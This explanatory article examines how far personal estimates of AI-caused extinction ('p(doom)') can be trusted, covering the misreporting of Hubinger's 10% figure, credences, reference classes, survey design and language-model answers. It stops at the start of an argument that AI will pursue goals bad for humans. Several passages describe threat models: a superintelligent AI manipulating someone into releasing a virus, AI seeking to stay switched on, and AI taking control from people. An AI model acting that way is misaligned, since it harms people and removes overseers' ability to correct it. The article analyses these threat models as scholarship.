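# Whether to trust personal probabilities of AI catastrophe

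## Personal probabilities, catastrophe and deep uncertainty

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's degree of belief that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. AI researchers, executives, forecasters and people outside the field have given figures from near 0 to near 100%. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, published by l-express.ca, cites a New York Times article that traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised it. These figures are personal judgements rather than frequencies counted from past cases, and people disagree about how much weight governments and companies should give them when deciding what to do about AI.

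### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, or research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied on X the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his reply, in which he agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that he called the risk from current models low in a follow-up. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most capable people, arising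 from systems that improve themselves.

The BBC programme Newsnight then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about the figure. He said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

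Hubinger's sentence is specifically about the death of all humans within ten years of the post, so by September 2036. His figure is a lower bound, so someone whose estimate is 11% and someone whose estimate is 60% could both have written the sentence. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* pointed out that the view is his own and not Anthropic's.

Retellings lost much of this within days. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the deadline as "this decade", while the article itself correctly says "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post word for word but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". A CNN story carried by Scripps News opens with "within the decade" and says "within 10 years" in the next paragraph. The confusion may have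 begun with Coxon's phrase about the end of the decade, which the L.A. Times also quotes.

News reports dropped or changed other details besides the deadline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "greater than" sign and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post. A reporter on PBS changed "I personally think" to "We think", and l-express.ca attributed the 10% to Coxon.

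Moving the deadline from 2036 to 2030 changes the claim considerably. If we assume, for the arithmetic, that the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years implies about a 4.4% chance between the post and the end of 2030. Conversely, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies a chance of nearly 22% over the full ten years. Hubinger is worried about systems that do not exist yet, so he presumably puts more of the danger in the later years, which would widen the gap.

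### Credence, and how it differs from a frequency

A credence, also called a personal or subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. The traditional way to measure one is through bets. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.1 regards £10 as the fair price, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 against.

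Bets also show what makes a set of credences coherent. Suppose the same person has a credence of 0.1 in rain and 0.95 in no rain. They consider £10 a fair price for the rain ticket and £95 for the no-rain ticket, so they will pay £105 for the pair. One ticket pays £100 and the other pays nothing, so they lose £5 whether or not it rains. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s argued in this way that a person avoids every such guaranteed loss only if their credences obey the ordinary rules of probability. These rules only restrict how credences relate to one another, so 0.01 for extinction and 0.99 for survival is just as coherent as 0.9 and 0.1.

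The betting definition is hard to apply to extinction, because a ticket that pays out if everybody dies is worthless to its holder. One solution is to pay the person in advance. Ignoring interest, someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction by 2036 should accept £90 today in return for a promise to repay £100 in 2036 if people are still here, although the price also depends on how much they would enjoy the money beforehand. Another solution is to ask them whether they think extinction by 2036 is more or less likely than drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten.

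A frequency comes from counting cases in a group. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* divides the World Health Organization's figure of more than a million road deaths a year by a world population of about 8 billion and gets a yearly risk of roughly 0.01%. This still requires judgment, because an individual's risk depends on age, country and time spent driving, and somebody has to choose which group to count. Nobody can calculate the risk of AI catastrophe this way, because there is no known group of planets that built superintelligence in which to count those that died.

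Shendruk concludes that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" and therefore meaningless. The description of where the number comes from is fair, but calling it meaningless needs further argument, because beliefs about one-off events can be well or poorly founded, as a jury's beliefs about guilt can. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, takes the better position that one can put a number on the danger as long as everybody takes it as a level of subjective confidence and not as lottery odds.

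Reading these figures requires two more terms. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim assuming another is true. Suppose 30 of 100 mornings are overcast, and rain follows on 18 of those 30. The probability of rain given an overcast morning is 18/30, or 60%. The probability that a morning is overcast and rain follows is 18%. If A is rain and B is an overcast morning, then P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B), here 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Someone who hears "60%" without the "given" will badly overestimate how many of all mornings are overcast and followed by rain.

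Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, a forecaster who gives 10% to each of fifty events is well calibrated at 10% if about five of them occur. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

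A forecast of human extinction cannot be scored against a batch of similar outcomes. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made forecasters accountable by fixing an objective outcome and a deadline and then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the outcome is the death of everyone. Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If people are still here in September 2036, a forecaster who said 10% will have given that result a probability of 0.9 and one who said 50% will have given it 0.5, so the result favours the lower figure by less than two to one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told CNN that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. No single outcome can refute Hubinger's figure, so in that sense it fails her test, as does any probability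 strictly between 0 and 1 for a single event. People can still check the forecaster's record on related questions. For this reason, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project that Tetlock has joined, has AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters, starting at the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds.

### What a stated p(doom) refers to

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Grey and Segerie (2025) define their terms more strictly in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. A catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. An existential risk threatens a loss from which humanity could never recover its full potential, such as extinction, or permanent disempowerment by AI systems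 or by a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. An existential catastrophe in this sense must be at least as probable as extinction, because it includes extinction.

Reports attach Hinton's range of 10% to 20% to different outcomes. In an interview that Fortune reported, he gave it as the chance that AI systems "will take over". NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gives the same range for catastrophic harm, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives it for human extinction. The published versions do not show whether Hinton thinks that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, whether the range is too rough for him to adjust between questions, or whether reporters have swapped the outcomes. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)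 goes further and mistakenly treats Hubinger's figure for extinction, the 10% to 25% that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gives for civilisational catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty as "different numbers on the same claim".

Different deadlines make estimates just as hard to compare. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%. NDTV Profit contrasts this with Hinton's 10% to 20%, but gives no date for Hinton's figure. One person could hold both figures without contradiction. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, so its upper limit for the same outcome is ten times higher at the later date. A speaker's expectations about timing also affect the estimate. According to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026), Hinton's horizon has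 shrunk from 30 to 50 years to perhaps ten or less. That change would raise any estimate he gave for the next decade, even if his view of the eventual danger stayed the same.

Speakers also often leave out the conditions on their estimates. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone dies if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods, but this claim doesn't include an estimate of whether anybody will. A speaker may also give a probability that assumes the precautions they expect people to take, or one that assumes nobody makes any further effort. Maxwell's phrase "without proper safeguards" changed Hubinger's figure from the first kind of estimate to the second.

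Suppose two colleagues agree on everything. They think very capable AI has a 50% chance of existing by 2036 and 90% by 2100. If it arrives, they see a 20% chance that an existential catastrophe follows at once, given the safety work they expect, and a 40% chance if all such work stopped today. They think one in four of these catastrophes would kill everyone.

| Question that the colleague answers | Working | Reported p(doom) |
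|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2036 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2036 | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 18% |
| Existential catastrophe, given very capable AI | 0.2 | 20% |
| Existential catastrophe, given very capable AI and no further safety work | 0.4 | 40% |

When one colleague says 2.5% and the other says 40%, a newspaper may report a sixteenfold disagreement even though the two agree and are estimating different things. It is just as easy to miss a real disagreement when two people give the same number. If someone puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and shares the colleagues' one-in-four ratio of extinction to existential catastrophe, they are committed to a 40% chance of existential catastrophe by that date. They are four times as worried as someone whose 10% already covers every existential catastrophe.

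### Deep uncertainty

Clearer wording would narrow the spread of figures, but large differences would probably remain. Scribner's list runs from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who considers doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. That gap is hard to explain by supposing that the two have different time periods in mind.

The economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of such situations in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can work out the probabilities, either from the structure of the situation, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to be grouped with others to find a rate. Knight thought people still form estimates in these cases and have to act on them, but can't base them on calculation or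 records. Human extinction caused by AI is a case of uncertainty in this sense.

Decision analysts have since broadened Knight's idea of uncertainty, which concerned a shortage of cases. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study of long-term policy by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, describes deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. Deep uncertainty can therefore exist even when everyone has a precise probability, if those probabilities conflict and nobody has a method for choosing among them that the others accept. With AI, people disagree about all three: whether training will produce systems with dangerous goals, how likely each step towards disaster is, and how to weigh extinction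 against permanent disempowerment or against the benefits that a delay would postpone.

Deep uncertainty is not the same as a small probability. The chance that a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row is about one in a million, but it isn't deeply uncertain, because any two people who accept that the coin is fair will get the same answer. With AI catastrophe, the size of the probability is itself in dispute. A middling probability can also come with or without deep uncertainty. A person may give 50% to heads on a coin they have tested a thousand times and 50% to heads on a bent coin they have never seen tossed. Ten heads in a row should barely change the first estimate but should change the second a lot, and the 50% figure alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Hinton came closer to describing his state of mind when he told an interviewer, as Fortune reported, that the chance of a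 takeover was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%. He then offered 10% to 20% as a "wild guess".

### Three questions about trust

"Should anyone trust this number?" can mean at least three things, and a figure may pass on one and fail on another.

Trusting a personal probability can mean believing that the number is accurate. For a one-off event with no past frequency to go by, an accurate credence is roughly the one a person would reach by weighing all the available evidence well. Nobody can observe that credence directly, so any check has to examine the forecaster's record on other questions or the steps of the reasoning.

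Trusting a personal probability can also mean believing that it carries more information than a guess made in ignorance. This is a lower standard, but it is hard to apply because ignorance doesn't imply any particular number. Someone who knows nothing and splits their belief evenly between "doom" and "no doom" arrives at 50%. If they split it evenly between extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, doom gets two thirds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, think that AI forecasters fail to meet even this standard, because they draw on no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. But an employee of an AI company has seen unreleased systems and internal results, so Hubinger's alarm could be evidence about those even if his percentage is poorly judged. Outsiders cannot tell, though,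 how much of the 10% comes from what he has seen and how much from his general outlook, which he may well have held before he took the job.

Trusting a number can also mean judging it fit to settle a particular decision, and that depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1%, then it is worth taking at either 5% or 50%, and it hardly matters which is right. If the threshold is 12%, an estimate of "not unreasonably 10%" doesn't settle the decision. Hinton seems to intend his number for the first, easier kind of decision. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Guardian, he said that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He also said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

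A passenger can refuse a car ride on a hunch, but governments owe people more justification than that. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a policymaker who restricts people's freedom based on a probability must be able to explain that probability to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Even a forecaster with an excellent record would fail this requirement if they could not explain how they reached the number.

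## How people arrive at a number and report it

Most people who state a p(doom) do not publish how they reached it. Those who do usually start from cases that look comparable, or from an argument about how advanced AI would behave. They then look at what other people have said and adjust the result until it feels right. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal accepts that every such estimate contains some made-up numbers and thinks this helps explain why the estimates vary so much. In one survey titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

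### Reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases a person counts to get a frequency, or base rate, which serves as a first guess about a new case. Tetlock found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then consider what is special about the case.

Superhuman AI does not clearly belong to any such set. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried several and worked out what each implies about the danger from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at intellectual work in general.

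| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimates | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
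| Present AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The average in the top row is more than a thousand times the one in the bottom row. Freitas-Groff gets a probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He gets much higher figures, from 5% to 60%, for how far AGI would control the resources that humans now have. Humans, companies and states have taken over resources far more often than they have exterminated anyone. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe to fall between the two ranges.

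The row on inventions looks like a factual count but depends heavily on judgement. No invention has killed everybody, but estimating the risk as exactly zero would be overconfident. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). That is about 6% after seven inventions and about 0.6% after 81. These figures are close to the ends of his range, which he gets by counting broad categories of invention in one calculation and individual inventions in the other. Another common correction adds one whole extinction and one whole survival, which would roughly double both results.

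A count of zero extinctions is also weak evidence, because nobody would be left to count if there had been one. The same problem affects the argument that people have always predicted the end of the world and always been wrong. Anyone alive to list these predictions will find that they all failed, however dangerous the world has been. The list still shows that people can be confident about doom on very poor grounds, which is a good reason to examine the grounds for predicting an AI catastrophe.

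Even with plentiful data, an estimate may be unreliable if it extrapolates too far. titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths follows a regular mathematical curve, and extends the curve to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism over the next fifty years, which titotal advises against taking seriously. The death tolls in the data span about three powers of ten and the extrapolation needs seven more, so a slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. A similar curve for deaths caused by AI would have far fewer points and would describe present systems, which are not the ones people fear.

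Critics of the method complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low number depends on. In his table, most of the support for a high number comes from what humans did to other animals. That seems a fair defence, but it means that people already need a view about what superhuman AI would be like to choose the class.

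### Arguments about mechanism

People defend such a view by describing how a disaster would happen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, for example, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that a virus will not assemble itself from its parts. He says the order of steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be too.

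An exchange like this shows what the two sides would need to investigate. Xing relies on how hard biology is for today's researchers, while Larsen assumes a system much cleverer than those researchers, so the two disagree largely about how much intelligence helps with laboratory work. Evidence about AI in laboratories would help answer that question, but counting old inventions would not.

These arguments do not produce a number. Larsen says that his scenario is conceivable, but that could mean a probability of one in ten or one in a billion. Refuting it would also leave other routes to catastrophe open, including some that only a superhuman system would think of. People who want a number often split the argument into steps and multiply the probabilities, but they still have to come up with a probability for each step.

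### Other people's numbers

Someone who cannot judge the biology or the computer science may reasonably borrow an estimate from someone who can, because an expert's estimate can reflect years of reading and experience that the borrower lacks. This becomes a problem when the expert also took the figure from someone else.

titotal imagines a well-known thinker who gives 5% as the risk from some newly discovered danger. Several others read this and, when asked for their own estimates, stay close to 5%. Newcomers then see a crowd of clever people around 5% and treat it as the moderate position. Economists call this an information cascade: people follow earlier speakers instead of reporting what they would have concluded by themselves, so later reports add little information.

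When people announce their estimates in turn, the order can greatly affect the group's median. Suppose four people privately hold estimates of 5%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, with a median of 0.75%. They speak in that order, and everyone after the first reports the midpoint between their private estimate and the average of those already announced. The public estimates are then 5%, 3%, 2.25% and about 1.8%, with a median of 2.6%. If they speak in the reverse order, the median is 0.45%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but an outsider would see fairly close agreement in the first.

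### Adjusting by feel

The last step is to adjust the number for whatever the comparisons and arguments left out. Freitas-Groff encourages this and suggests doing it with odds. A probability of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a person who moves from 4% to 10% has decided that the further considerations multiply the odds by about 2.7. But Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction run from 0.03% to 4%, and a person who starts at 0.03% must multiply the odds by about 370 to reach 10%, so their final number depends almost entirely on the adjustment.

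People can also have bad reasons for adjusting an estimate, even when they believe they are being careful. titotal describes a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his figure is about 700 times too high. The example shows that modesty can inflate an estimate, but it doesn't show that this has happened with AI, where nobody has an equivalent of the geologists' estimate.

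Films about killer machines also make a disaster easy to imagine, which tends to raise estimates, while the habit of expecting tomorrow to resemble today lowers them. Errors in these estimates have no natural limit. Somebody guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is between ten thousand and a billion, but an unlikely event can have a probability of one in a thousand, one in a billion or far less. titotal concludes that these estimates are too uncertain to be informative. As with Hubinger's figure, though, the alarm behind an estimate may still be informative.

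### How the question changes the answer

The largest set of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has run four surveys of authors at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected 2,778 responses. Each respondent received one of three randomly chosen versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

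| Version of the question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. A journalist can therefore correctly report the answers to the first question as either "5%" or "one in six".

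The third version describes only one way in which AI could cause the outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the first. Yet the median and mean answers to it were higher. Each respondent saw only one version, so the answers are inconsistent between groups, not within any one person's responses. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture, as it does in experiments on judging combined events. Nearly all respondents also answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. Their median probability for "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction, was 5%. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.

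Changing the format of the answer can have a far larger effect. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. According to the passage titotal quotes, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

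titotal attributes the fall to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just encountered. A person who has just read about lightning thinks of lottery odds. A person asked for a percentage thinks of numbers between 1 and 100, and few people would naturally write 0.000003%. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the result does not show how much each contributed. It also comes from the general public, and AI researchers may be steadier. But the two medians cannot both be nearly right, and neither format is obviously neutral.

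Surveys, like individual speakers, also differ in what they count as a disaster. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe in this study could be a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction, so the results aren't necessarily more alarming than those of the AI Impacts surveys.

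### The 2024 survey, and who answered

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen from 16.2% to 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across the three versions, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, a political commentator, adds that a quarter of the answers were at 1% or below.

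A small change of opinion near the middle of the responses could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and few choose 7% or 8%. If 51% of respondents say 10% or more, the median is 10%, but if only 49% do, it may well drop to 5%. The modest rise in the mean fits this explanation. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" effects in both 2016 and 2022, although Zhang and colleagues got 2% with a similar question.

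Expected dates changed more over the same period. In 2016 the respondents as a group gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2024 survey the date was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. The two questions seem to describe almost the same achievement, and Portfolio reports that the researchers do not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Anyone who derives a p(doom) for 2050 from such dates will get very different results depending on which question they use.

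AI Impacts sent the 2024 invitation to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, or about 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake. The researchers think that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less in those venues. The answers were more than 18 months old when published.

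When only 10% or 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, those who are worried may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to this concern for the 2023 survey, which had the 15% rate. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

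That last result makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the median. It does not rule out that people who find the whole subject silly stayed away, because they would be missing from every subgroup. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of those who did not answer. The project also compared respondents with non-respondents on other characteristics. Women answered at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia answered at 84% of the usual rate and gave higher median risks, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the result.

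Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer and much smaller survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% thought it somewhat plausible. These answers do not convert into a p(doom), because one person may call a 5% chance "very plausible" while another may reserve the phrase for 60%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

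### Familiarity with the arguments

Sceptics are sometimes accused of not having read the case for concern, and some evidence supports this. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and got 111 replies. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The people least familiar with the ideas were the least concerned. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

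Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on an agreement scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most came from a single fellowship programme in AI safety. The scale also measures only agreement with a statement, so a concerned respondent could have had either 5% or 50% in mind.

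The correlation does not show who is right. People who can define herd immunity are probably more likely to trust vaccines, and people who can explain the twelve houses of the zodiac are probably more likely to trust astrology. Knowledge goes with belief in both cases, but the belief is well founded only in the first. Reading about AI safety may inform people about a real danger, people who are already worried may read more about it, or newcomers may absorb a community's opinions along with its vocabulary. Field also randomly assigned his respondents different texts to read. That kind of experiment can show whether an argument persuades people, but not whether it is sound. The most concerned respondents in his survey also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could likewise attribute their concern to ignorance.

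In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which fits poorly with the simple explanation that ignorance causes low estimates. That survey and Field's measured different things, and Field's was far smaller, so familiarity may still matter, but it does not seem to explain most of the disagreement.

### From private belief to public figure

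People change even carefully formed credences when they state them, most simply by rounding. Of the eleven public figures whose estimates Grey and Segerie list, almost all gave a round number or a range between round numbers, such as 10%, 20%, 50% or "10-25%". The exception is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, who gave 46%. Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale, but someone who puts the risk at 1 in 300 and someone who puts it at 1 in 300,000 must both choose between 0% and 1% if they answer in whole percentages.

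Speakers also have reasons to prefer one number to another. titotal suggests that safety researchers may be drawn to high estimates because these make their work more important. An employee of an AI company may want to reassure regulators, or may like the idea that the product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Field describes a debate in which people call each other "doomer" and "accelerationist", so people can also lose colleagues' respect over their estimates. A listener who knows that a speaker has such a motive still doesn't know how much to correct the number, and sometimes doesn't know in which direction.

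Anonymous answers remove some of this pressure by protecting people with unpopular views from embarrassment. The researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts can still influence one another, so if they agree in the final round, they did not reach that agreement independently.

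The figures that reach the public also depend on who chooses to speak. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade says the group is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because a laboratory pays her.

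Audiences are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard University. Before it began, their average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the average of the AI researchers in 2023. Some of the gap may come from changes in the question, which was adapted from the AI Impacts survey with an added note about unimpeded AI development and ranges to choose from instead of a blank space, or from the more than two years that had passed. But people who attend such a discussion are also more likely than most to be worried about extinction.

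### The answers of language models

Many people now ask AI systems such questions. In November, for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the general AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, from 33 developers. He asked each model five times and averaged its answers. The median of these averages was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

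Kauk averaged each model's answers across runs, while each researcher answered only once, so the comparison makes the models look a little more unanimous than they are. His figures for how much a model's answers varied between runs suggest that single answers would have had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 percentage points, instead of the 4.6 he reports. The researchers' standard deviation was 23 points, so the models' answers would still have varied much less.

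This agreement is weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. Those collections probably included the question, the published survey results and many articles about them. In 18% of their explanations the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk notes that more may have done so in reasoning that he did not analyse. Developers also train models to give acceptable answers, and 10% is a safe one because it neither dismisses the danger nor predicts disaster. Asking a second chatbot about p(doom) therefore does little to confirm the first one's answer.

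Two other results fit this explanation. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, although it widened the ranges they gave, and newer models gave estimates that were closer together but no higher on average. The explanation fits less well with the finding that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Kauk leaves open whether capable models draw on some knowledge of their own abilities or just reproduce a different part of what people have written. He suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether the 10% figure remains.

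## The four-link chain and its arithmetic

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has also explained how she reached an estimate of her own. In a 2023 talk, *Will AI end everything?*, she encouraged her audience to come up with their own figure before mixing it with anyone else's, partly to avoid an information cascade. She began with an argument in four steps:

1. People will at some point build very capable AI.
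2. This AI will pursue goals.
3. Those goals will be bad for humans.
4. The future will therefore turn out badly.

Grace was less interested in whether AI would kill everyone than in whether it would take control of the long-term future away from people. She chose this argument because she thinks it is the main one that leads people to very high estimates. An overall figure would also have to cover other ways AI could cause disaster. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) gives nine more, including that AI could speed up the development of other catastrophic technologies. Several of the ten describe the same disaster in different terms, so their probabilities cannot simply be added.

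### Very capable AI

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* assumes the first step, that people will at some point build AI at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and much better at some. It also assumes that nobody makes any special effort to reduce the danger, so its conclusion is about what happens by default.

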